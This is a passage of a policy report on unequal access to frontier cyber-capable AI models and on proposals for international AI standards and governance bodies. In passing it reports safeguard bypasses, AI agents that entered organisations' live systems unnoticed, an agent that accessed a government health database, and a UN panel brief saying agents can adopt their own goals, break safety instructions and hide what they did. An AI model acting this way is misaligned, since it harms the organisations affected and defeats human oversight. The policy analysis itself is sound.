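| Defenders cleared to use GPT-5.5 on 7 May | 30 | 25% | 16% | 14% |
| Glasswing partners added on 2 June | 56 | 46% | 31% | 26% |
| The same partners, if security checks took 30 more days | 86 | 71% | 47% | 40% |

The last row is hypothetical, but Anthropic did make new partners meet its security requirements before they could start. The loss is 100% for organisations that were never admitted.

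These figures are based on the assumptions that the average lag applies to Mythos Preview and that attackers had nothing comparable in the meantime. The first assumption has some support. Kimi K3, tested in July, got about three-quarters as far through the simulated company attack as the April version of Mythos Preview, so open-weight models were close after three months but had not caught up. The second assumption is doubtful because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, and it did about as well as Mythos Preview on UK AISI's expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 has safeguards, but an attacker may find a way past them.

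The calculation also treats every day of access as equally valuable. The first weeks are probably worth more, since a new model finds the easiest flaws first. But a country without the model still benefits when partners fix software it uses. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found about 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, some 400 of them serious, and the repairs benefit its customers everywhere. Nobody in Glasswing is likely to have scanned a small country's tax system, though, so the full loss applies to software like that.

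Finding flaws helps only if somebody fixes them. Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and by June it saw checking, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck. An organisation that already has many unfixed flaws gains little from finding more of them 56 days sooner.

### What equitable access means

Equitable access can mean that everyone gets the same warning at the same time, that everyone can use the same tools, or that everyone is equally able to act on what they learn. A country can have one of these without the others. In May, for example, euro-area banks had the ECB's warning about Mythos but did not have access to the model.

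Nepal received a warning about software flaws but could respond only crudely. After researchers using AI found flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, Nepali banks and government agencies took affected sites offline as a precaution, according to Nepali Times' *Is your money safe when banks go AI?*. The article mentions no breach, so the precaution may have been sensible. But customers still lost service, in a country where QR-code payments almost doubled in 2024/25, to 326 million.

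India's experience shows that giving defensive tools to a few organisations does not protect the rest. India had Glasswing partners from June, but in October its cybersecurity agency disclosed that AI agents being tested had entered live systems at Indian organisations and read confidential records without the organisations noticing.

Spain's central bank, Banco de España, made the most direct request for tools. Its paper *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) argues that firms outside the United States need access to Glasswing or something similar because the risk is global and systemic. It also asks for worldwide arrangements to test new models and share the findings, and suggests the Financial Stability Board, which Anthropic briefed on Mythos in May, as one forum. However, the paper cautions that nobody has fully validated Anthropic's claims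 and that the announcement might be partly commercial.

International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff put more weight on the ability to act. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) warn of a widening "global security divide". Poorer countries run much the same cloud services and operating systems as rich ones, but have fewer specialists to defend them. Their banks also buy more custom-made software from small vendors, who are slow to issue patches, and even a prompt patch may go uninstalled for lack of staff. AI is less effective against custom-made systems, at least for now, which partly offsets these disadvantages.

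Adrian and colleagues ask for technical assistance, better threat intelligence and supervision that matches a country's resources. They would use scarce computing power to scan software from the vendors behind payment and settlement systems, where one repair protects many banks. This seems the best use of a small budget. But they do not explain how a country outside the access programmes would obtain a frontier model for this.

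The ESRB is more cautious and tells EU institutions that they cannot assume early access to future models. It notes that licences, staff and dealings with regulators cost a small bank almost as much as a large one, and suggests that banks extend their existing joint security schemes to frontier AI. It also says enforcing the EU's AI Act might help, although the Act's duties on companies that sell in the EU cannot force them to sell there. In November the ECB added that unequal access to advanced models is a risk even for banks with strong security, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

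Chatham House concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. A group of them could negotiate one access agreement with a developer and offer something in return, such as testing capacity or a large joint contract. They would probably get better terms this way than each would alone.

The table shows how far the main proposals and programmes go.

| Proposal or programme | Same warning at the same time | Same tools | Same ability to act |
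|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Only through partners' patches | For about 200 chosen organisations | Slightly, through donations to open-source security |
| OpenAI's access programmes | Not their purpose | For verified defenders and clients of vetted security firms | Partly, through training and support |
| Banco de España | Shared findings, without set timing | Yes, for firms outside the United States | Mainly for Europe |
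| Adrian and colleagues | Better intelligence, without set timing | For critical vendors, with no stated route | Yes, as a main request |
| ESRB | Coordination, mainly within the EU | Through joint schemes | Through joint schemes |
| *Collective cyberdefense*, the open letter | Worldwide sharing, without set timing | Faster growth of trusted access | Public money for services that lack staff |

None of them promises that everyone will hear about an unpatched flaw at the same moment, and there are good reasons for that.

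### The case for keeping the circle small

Anyone who receives early warning of an unpatched flaw could leak it, have it stolen or use it in an attack. Many governments both defend their own networks and break into other people's, so a national agency that learns of a flaw in a widely used email server may well be tempted to keep it secret and exploit it. Even a vague hint is dangerous now that AI agents can use it to find the flaw.

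Recipients of early warnings do sometimes leak them. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese security company, Hangzhou DPTech, from a programme that gives security firms details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Good figures on how often leaks happen are hard to find, so this example uses an invented rate. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking a given warning, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 recipients and 63% with 200.

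If a new recipient leaks an early warning, the harm falls mostly on other people. Suppose the warning saves an ordinary company $10,000 in expected losses, while a leak before the patch would cost all other users $5 million. Admitting the company is worthwhile only if its chance of causing a leak is below 0.2%. A distributor that could use the time to prepare a fix for thousands of customers, saving them $1 million, would be worth admitting with up to a 20% chance of a leak. The list of recipients should therefore favour those who can protect many others, wherever they are. An exchange that adds one member per country for the sake of fairness may leave every country less safe.

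Some recipients also cannot use an early warning to protect themselves. A mail server operator who heard about the Exim flaw on 7 May, for example, would have had no defence except to wait for the patch, and could have used the early details only to attack others.

Access to a model is easier to control than a warning, because the developer can monitor what users do and close their accounts. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. But each new organisation adds passwords that attackers could steal, and broad safeguards are a poor substitute for choosing users carefully. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level cyber abilities to everyone. It was able to launch Fable 5 a week later because it made the classifiers block many harmless requests as well. After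 the Amazon report it added a classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary debugging more often than before. A defender in Nairobi could therefore use Fable 5 from July but not get much of the help that a Glasswing partner gets from Mythos 5.

The argument for restricting access is strongest in the days before a patch is released and for the few models that are clearly more capable than the rest. It weakens once the patch is public. Attackers can then work out the flaw from the patch, so warning all organisations at the same time gives away no secret, and those that learn of the patch late are the easiest targets.

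### Testing the compromises

Anthropic has declined to name the organisations it added in June, but it has given one clue to how it chose them. For most partners, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a reasonable way to find the software that matters most to the world, but it works badly for small countries. Fewer than 20 countries have 100 million inhabitants, and an attack that stopped every payment in Nepal would affect only about 30 million people. A published rule could admit any organisation whose failure would affect either 100 million people or, for example, a third of a country's population. It could also set a deadline for decisions and state the security requirements, so that rejected applicants would know what to fix.

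The criteria should also cover withdrawing access. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first two. The US government could agree to suspend foreign users' access only when a bypass scores above a certain level. CAISI, which has already tested Fable 5's safeguards, could do the scoring, since a developer that loses sales during a suspension should not do it alone. Such an agreement would make sovereign access risk more predictable, though a government that sees a national emergency can still ignore it.

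**Regional response teams.** One team could receive early warnings on behalf of many countries. At the invented leak rate above, telling an agency in each of Africa's 54 states would carry a 24% chance of a leak, compared with 0.5% for telling a single regional team. The team would lose this advantage if it passed on the details, so it would have to help countries prepare without sharing them. It could count the servers in the region that run the affected software, translate the instructions, and ask national agencies to have staff on duty on a certain day without saying why. All 54 agencies would then get usable instructions within minutes of the patch's release.

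There is little evidence yet on how well this would work. Member states would have to trust a team that knew about their weaknesses before they did, and the team would be an attractive target for spies. It would make sense to start with flaws that are a few days from a patch, because a mistake would do less harm.

A country does not need its own account with a developer if someone who has one can scan its software. OpenAI has come closest to allowing this. Since June, vetted security companies have been able to use GPT-5.5 in the products and services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI widened the scheme in August, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). In principle, a Kenyan bank could hire one of these companies and get much of the benefit of a restricted model without passing the developer's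 checks itself.

The security firm then holds a list of unpatched flaws in another country's payment system. A contract can require the firm to give the results only to the owner and delete its own copy, but the owner can't easily check that it has complied. Sovereign access risk also remains, since a US order could stop the firm from serving foreigners. Mint's *Futile to resist?*, an opinion piece, adds that customers may become locked in to one company's systems. For a country's most sensitive software, a sensible mix would be an open-weight model on its own computers for regular scans and an outside firm for occasional deeper ones. The open-weight model would be six or seven months behind the best closed models, but it would still find flaws that nobody had looked for.

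Anthropic's original commitment to Glasswing was up to $100 million in usage credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security. The credits pay for finding flaws, and the donations go to the people who have to fix them. Mint reports that OpenAI has since pledged $1 billion to widen access to its defensive tools, training and other help. The total will matter less than how much reaches poorer countries and how much is credit for OpenAI's own products.

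Even well-funded organisations need skilled people. Crisanto and colleagues cite a Verizon study which found that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of critical flaws, down from 38% the year before. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects that when attackers and defenders have similar AI tools, the advantage will go to whoever still has human skills that AI lacks. Training is therefore the only one of these compromises that directly addresses the ability to act.

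Training is also the slowest option. Someone who began a security course when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April would rarely have been ready to run a bank's defences by October, when the head start was shrinking. Training prepares a country for later models if the graduates stay. A government that pays its analysts a fraction of what they could earn abroad may lose them to foreign employers, so donors would do well to fund salaries as well as courses.

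## Hosting the work in a coalition of the United States or its partners

Over lunch in Évian, France, the heads of the leading AI companies and the G7 leaders discussed an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. Five days earlier, the US government had cut foreign users off from Anthropic's two newest models. The idea for the forum came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who published a version in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would test models before release. On 21 September, OpenAI proposed technical standards that each country could adopt in its own way.

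| Question | Altman's forum | Hassabis's standards body | OpenAI's September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | The United States | A US body under federal oversight, with mostly industry money | The United States, with other governments |
| Who may join? | Nations and companies that follow the rules | Any developer whose model meets the "frontier" benchmarks | AI safety institutes and other technical bodies |
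| What do the standards cover? | Safety, with impartial analysis of capabilities and risks | Tests for cyber, biological and other dangers, and for deception | Capabilities, safeguards, human oversight of automated research, incident reports |
| What do members gain? | Access to frontier models | Prestige, and later the right to deploy in the US market | Comparable evidence and secure channels for warnings |
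| What is binding? | The rules, as a condition of access | Nothing at first; later, passing the tests before US deployment | Nothing, unless a government writes the standards into its own law |

### Altman's forum: access for those who follow the rules

Altman called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" as early as July 2024, to help a democratic vision of AI prevail over an authoritarian one, according to Axios (2024). His 2026 op-ed offers a clearer bargain, in which an international forum would make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* by Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs. The forum would include government representatives and independent technical experts. Altman also wants it to restrain the labs themselves, because commercial pressure can push them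 into an unsafe race, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

As described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to models and markets as leverage.

It is less clear who could join. In Évian, Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries". But Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea also took part in the discussion, and Altman sat beside Egypt's president, whose government would probably fail a strict test of democracy. The op-ed's wording is broader, since any kind of state could in principle follow the rules. A test based on conduct is also easier to defend to states outside the forum, because they can change how they act more easily than how they are governed.

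Continued access was an attractive offer after the June order, but the order also showed that OpenAI cannot guarantee it. Because a country could follow every rule and still lose access to the models, members would need a commitment from Washington about when it could suspend their access, who would decide and how much notice they would get.

The forum also lacks a foundation in US law. Lehane wrote in July that federal legislation would provide a strong one. In September, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the United States needs credible standards at home to lead abroad. Congress had not passed such a law by early December. Lehane hopes that matching laws in California, New York and Illinois will create a national standard in practice, but states cannot commit the country to an international agreement.

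Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, advised the G7 to accept the industry's offer of help only if the resulting agreement is enforceable, according to SiliconANGLE. The penalty in Altman's bargain, loss of access, would hurt a country that buys frontier models much more than a company that builds them.

### Hassabis's body: a US test for every frontier model

Hassabis's design is the most detailed of the three. He bases it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US stockbrokers under government oversight. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he explains how a similar body would handle a new AI model.

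The body would first publish benchmarks with thresholds. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would share it for review up to 30 days before release. The body would then work with federal agencies and the US National Labs, which do much of the government's weapons research, to test the model. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk fields, and whether the model tried to deceive people or get round safeguards. After release, the developer would work with the body to fix any critical vulnerability.

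Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could apply to open and closed models from any country, but models below the thresholds would be exempt. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The design includes a sensible plan for keeping tests current. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter and replace those that models had mastered. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

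The entry rule is weaker because, before release, only the developer can run the benchmarks that determine whether a model counts as frontier. A developer could avoid the review by delaying those tests or reporting a score just below the threshold. Others could check the score once the model was public, but it would then be too late for a review before release. The body could reduce the problem by adding a second trigger that is harder to hide, such as the computing power used in training.

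Hassabis wants independent experts to hold most of the seats on the board, alongside industry, government and open-source representatives, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). An independent majority matters because the companies under review would supply most of the money. Three policy specialists argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the design of a FINRA-style regulator will decide whether it works.

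The proposal quickly won support from company leaders, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, Block's Jack Dorsey and Box's Aaron Levie (Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Anthropic's Dario Amodei would go further and give a federal agency the power to block a release from the first day. These endorsements suggest that US developers would submit to a voluntary review, but they are weaker evidence that those developers would accept a failing grade, and none came from a Chinese developer.

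Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026. On 28 September, however, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies planned to create one themselves, although they had first wanted federal oversight. A private authority could start sooner because it would not have to wait for Congress. But it could not keep untested models out of the US market, and exclusion from that market is the only pressure that Hassabis's plan puts on foreign developers. On 29 September, companies made voluntary safety commitments to the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

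### OpenAI's plan: common measurements, national decisions

Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that OpenAI published its September plan after talks between the United States and China and shortly before Altman spoke at the United Nations. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* divides the plan into two parts: a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other, and a set of common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents.

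Much of the plan concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research needed to build their successors. OpenAI wants common measures of progress towards it and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Countries would also agree on severity levels for incidents and thresholds for reporting them, NDTV Profit reports.

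Automated AI research is harder to measure from outside than hacking ability. An institute can give a finished model a simulated network to attack, but the best evidence on automated research is in the developer's own records of how many experiments AI agents ran, how much staff time they saved and who approved the next step. A standard for self-improvement would therefore have to give evaluators access to the company as well as to its models.

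Each government would decide whether and how to put the standards into its own law. OpenAI says the standards would not involve licensing, mandatory pre-release review or model approval. The plan is easy to join because a state gives up no power by taking part. Unlike the bargain Altman offered in July, it does not make access to models a reward for compliance.

OpenAI does want binding rules within the United States. Two weeks earlier, Lehane had asked Congress for mandatory safety regulation and written that governments also need shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The two positions are compatible if enough countries turn the common measurements into law. If they don't, governments will agree on how dangerous a model is and still respond differently.

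Of the three plans, OpenAI's is the most relevant to threat intelligence. It calls for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about vulnerabilities and threats. An operator in Nairobi would benefit only if the governments using these channels agreed to pass warnings across borders before the details were public.

OpenAI argues that the United States is "well positioned to lead" because it is at the forefront of AI and has influence in finance, trade, defence and technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for stronger common standards the same week, but Jawa Pos reported in the headline of *AS Tolak Usulan OpenAI dan Anthropic, Standar AI Global Terancam Buntu* (2026) that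 the United States had rejected OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals.

### The network of AI safety institutes

OpenAI would build on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the US government launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. OpenAI's list of countries with suitable institutes also includes Germany and India, which are not separate members, so its plan would probably require a larger network.

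The network has no legal powers, so it cannot make a developer hand over a model, punish one that refuses, or require a member to adopt its methods. An institute gets access to unreleased models through its own agreements with companies or under its own country's law. The network's main products have been the joint tests in ten languages and the 2026 guidance on running evaluations.

US policy changed soon after the launch. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom now coordinates it.

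The network's technical work continued under its new name. The United States remained a member, CAISI tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July 2026, and the members published more detailed guidance than they had under the old name. But the guidance covers how to measure a model, not what a government should do about a bad result. US policy may have narrowed the agenda, although members would have found measurement easier to agree on anyway. The narrower mandate may also have helped keep the United States in the network.

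In September 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed three possible groups of countries for setting standards. The first consists of the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a May 2024 statement on AI safety: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The second adds China to the United States and its partners, and the third is open to all states. Because different standards may suit different groups, the paper suggests that all three could work in parallel, with the institutes keeping the work consistent.

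Only the first track has produced common testing methods so far. The network's membership is close to that of the group that signed the Seoul declaration, although Kenya belongs without having signed, and Germany and Italy take part only through the EU. On the second track, the United States and China have announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but no shared tests. China prefers the third track and has called for an organisation open to every country.

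Kenya's membership shows that a small coalition can include countries that are not rich. Kenya also has different needs, because it has many systems to defend and no frontier developer to supervise. But it cannot speak for the other 53 African states, and membership in the network does not entitle it to restricted models or to warnings about unpatched flaws.

### The Paris Call

In November, France started a coalition that the United States did not lead and that companies could join by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The call is based on the idea that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks", as quoted by BetaKit. Its commitments fall into three groups.

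The signatories intend to base their common evaluation framework on the existing work of the institutes' network, according to ABC Color.

On accountability, developers promise to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models. They also promise stronger internal oversight and a way to interrupt a model that goes wrong. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, which would have helped Hugging Face in July.

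To get earlier warning, governments plan better alerts about serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. If any employee can use these channels, they would cover the engineers whom California's law leaves out.

The six signatory states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Reports differ on the number of companies because seven took part in the meeting but ten signed the text: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives these names from a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office, along with four civil society signatories: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri.

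The number of companies that signed the Call is a poor measure of how much of the danger it covers. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable cyber models, but Black Forest Labs is known for images and Synthesia for video. Google did not sign, and its signature would have added more coverage than those of several smaller companies did.

The leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, and the United States sent its Treasury secretary, but none of the four countries has signed the Call. Of the nine countries in the institutes' network, only Canada and France have signed. The Call relies on the network's testing methods, but the network's two most active testers, Britain and the United States, have not signed it. Britain may prefer a larger forum. Libnanews (2026) reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's institute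 and plans to give AI a prominent place when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that states may choose different ways of overseeing models.

President Emmanuel Macron wrote afterwards that everyone at the meeting had made commitments on three priorities, as NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports. That overstates the agreement, since many participants did not sign. The French communiqué contains no timetable or penalties. The public repository of test results would be a good early check on the Call, because anyone could see whether it exists and which companies have contributed.

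### Speed, trust and expertise

Supporters of a small coalition expect it to move faster than a body with nearly 200 members, and the institutes' quick work on testing guidance lends this some support. But a small membership is not enough. Hassabis needed only one government and a few companies, yet his allies were still planning the body in late September. The network probably moved quickly because its members sent technical staff to agree on technical questions, and a larger body could do the same through a committee.

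Trust is a better argument, since allies can share secret tests and unpatched flaws with each other that they would never show a universal body. But the June order weakened this argument where the United States is the host. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, critics fear that Hassabis's plan would leave Washington able to cut off access and merely give it a smoother way to do so. Hassabis proposes no limit on the US government's power to suspend foreign access. An ally might reasonably trust American engineers with its test results and still keep a second supplier for its hospitals.

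Expertise is currently a strong argument for hosting the work in a small coalition, because few governments can test a frontier model and most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI lists this uneven spread of knowledge among the problems that common standards should solve. A coalition would make the problem worse if it kept the expertise among its first members. Training evaluators from other countries would gradually weaken the argument for keeping the coalition small.

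A coalition led by the AI companies' home government could also put foreign rivals at a disadvantage. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that new rules would require, so they could comply with rules that a foreign rival might struggle to meet. Hassabis and OpenAI would both limit the heaviest duties to frontier developers. That protects small firms, but it does less for a foreign company that has just reached the frontier and would have to show its best model to a body that its American competitors fund.

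### Would outsiders follow the rules?

States left out of a coalition have had no say in its standards and may see them as a way to protect American companies. China is the most important case because its developers are closest to the US frontier. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, the only reason Hassabis gives foreign companies to submit is access to the US market. Altman adds access to the models themselves as a second incentive.

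Access to the American market can give a company that sells directly to Americans a reason to submit its models for review. Suppose a new model earns most of its money at a steady rate over its first six months. A developer that held it back worldwide for a 30-day review would lose about 16% of those sales. If the developer was sure the model would pass, it would do better to submit than to give up the American market as long as more than 16% of its sales were in the United States. If it thought the model had only an even chance of passing, that threshold would be about 28%.

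The developer could also release the model immediately in every other country and make only American customers wait. Submitting would then almost always be profitable, because the developer would delay US sales instead of losing them. But the review would no longer protect anyone from an attacker abroad, who could use the model for a month before the testers had finished. To prevent this, other large markets would have to require the same review on the same dates.

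The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents in July before going public. Both companies want European customers, so this is evidence only that market access influences firms that want to sell there.

Open-weight models are much harder to control this way. A US rule could stop American cloud companies from hosting an untested model, but people elsewhere could still download it, and so could Americans willing to break the rule. The developer may lose little, especially if it gives the weights away to win users. Some developers reject the reasoning behind the rule. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access and not from technological barriers, according to TechCentral. The coalition could not delay the release of such a model, but it could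 test the model afterward without asking permission, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, and publish what defenders need to know.

The offer of access to models appeals mainly to countries that have no frontier developer. Kenya could accept the coalition's rules without giving up much and might gain a lot. China has much less to gain because it already has capable models, although its cooperation would do more to reduce the danger. For other countries, the value of access depends on the alternatives. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind in cyber ability, a country that stays out gives up roughly that much progress. This is a serious loss for people defending a payment system, but many ministries could accept it in return for a model that no foreign government can switch off.

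The two incentives could reinforce each other. Access to models might persuade dozens of countries to join. If each then required the coalition's tests before a model could go on sale, a Chinese developer would risk losing many markets instead of one. OpenAI's September plan would not produce this result by itself, because it leaves each country free to ignore the standards. The members would need to agree on a common sales rule and be large enough customers for a developer to care.

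Using access as a reward also harms the members. A bank outside the coalition may run the same software as a bank inside it, and attackers who break into one can learn how to break into the other. If the coalition refused defensive help to outsiders to pressure their governments, it would leave some of its own members' suppliers and customers exposed. It could avoid much of this harm by reserving early access to new models for members but sharing warnings and patches with every country once a flaw is public.

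## Hosting the work in a body open to all states

A testing standard from a body open to all states would be easier to defend at the World Trade Organization than one from a coalition of allies. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade counts a body as international only if its membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, so a coalition limited to allies would not qualify. If the coalition's members all required its tests before a model could be sold, a Chinese developer that lost access to their markets could ask Beijing to file a complaint, and the members could not argue that they had followed an international standard. This advantage of an open body depends on whether the agreement covers AI models sold as online services.

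Open bodies also give Nepal the same formal say as Germany. But most are slow, and few can keep information secret from their own members.

### What the UN has set up since 2024

In September 2024 an advisory body appointed by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, published seven recommendations on AI policy. It called for light institutions to fill the gaps between existing ones. It considered an AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but decided not to recommend one yet.

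| Recommendation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Exists; first report in July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Exists; first session in July 2026, second due in May 2027 |
| AI standards exchange | Partly exists, as a database and a summit theme |
| Capacity development network | UN agencies and individual states offer training separately |
| Global fund for AI | Guterres was still asking for the money in February |
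| Global data framework | No agreed framework |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does part of the job |

The standards exchange is the closest of these to a common testing standard. The advisory body wanted standards writers, companies and scientists to keep a shared register of definitions and tests and to identify gaps. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, started a database of AI standards with ISO and IEC in 2025. ITU's *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026* (2026) lists the exchange as a theme of its annual summit. A database helps officials find out which standards exist, but someone still has to choose between them if two set different computing budgets for the same test.

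The fund would matter most to poorer countries. Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) reports that Guterres wants $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power. That is three times what OpenAI has pledged towards its own defensive tools and training, and the UN's money would not have to be spent on any one company's products. The UN warned in a 2025 report on funding such work that countries without this help could become mere consumers of other people's AI or suppliers of its raw materials.

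### The scientific panel and the dialogue

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN members has one vote, created the panel and the dialogue in a single resolution. It adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Two are American and two are Chinese. Eight come from Africa, which has only one country in the network of AI safety institutes. The panel may assess evidence but is not supposed to prescribe policy.

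In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and it described the institutions that could provide independent assessments as embryonic. It also cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A universal body would have to borrow most of its expertise because so few countries can test a frontier model, but the countries that can't test one have the most to gain from a body that shares results with everybody.

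The panel has since shown that it can work fairly quickly. On 21 September it published a brief on the Hugging Face incident, two months after OpenAI's first public notice and 26 days after the company's technical report. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises the brief. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

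The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Incident reporting has no agreed definition of this kind, and governments would more readily adopt one written by scientists from every region than one written in California. A regulator would still have to decide how many failures make control unreliable.

The panel's briefs are faster to produce than its annual reports but go through less scientific scrutiny, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment, which leaves time for extensive review but would be far too slow for AI. The AI panel also cannot demand a company's records, so it depends on what the company and its chosen investigators publish.

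Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not explained how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Governments had already disagreed about the panel's independence when they negotiated the resolution, because the bloc of developing countries wanted states to have more influence over the panel's administration and nominations. Independence would matter more if the panel received confidential incident reports, because developers would want to know which governments could see them.

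The dialogue reached more people but produced less material that a standards writer could use. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended the session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

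The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement identified by the two chairs: AI has promise for development if countries build capacity as well as access; gaps in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights and children need protection; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. These points don't settle how to run a test or what to put in an incident report. According to the UN's transcript of a session on making national approaches compatible, a speaker from the UN's intellectual property agency said the aim was to let different systems work together without a single model of governance. An agreed incident form would fit that aim well, and the second session could take it up.

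The first report and the first dialogue came 22 months after the advisory body's recommendations. That is long enough for open-weight models to catch up with the best closed models' cyber abilities about three times.

### The Security Council in September 2026

Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can bind all UN members. On 23 September, France, which held the presidency that month, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that Australia's prime minister disclosed the same day that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

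Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that four outside speakers asked for much of what the 2026 proposals contain. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman repeated OpenAI's requests for common measurements and secure channels for warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted a notification system limited to incidents that matter for global security, which would keep the number of reports manageable.

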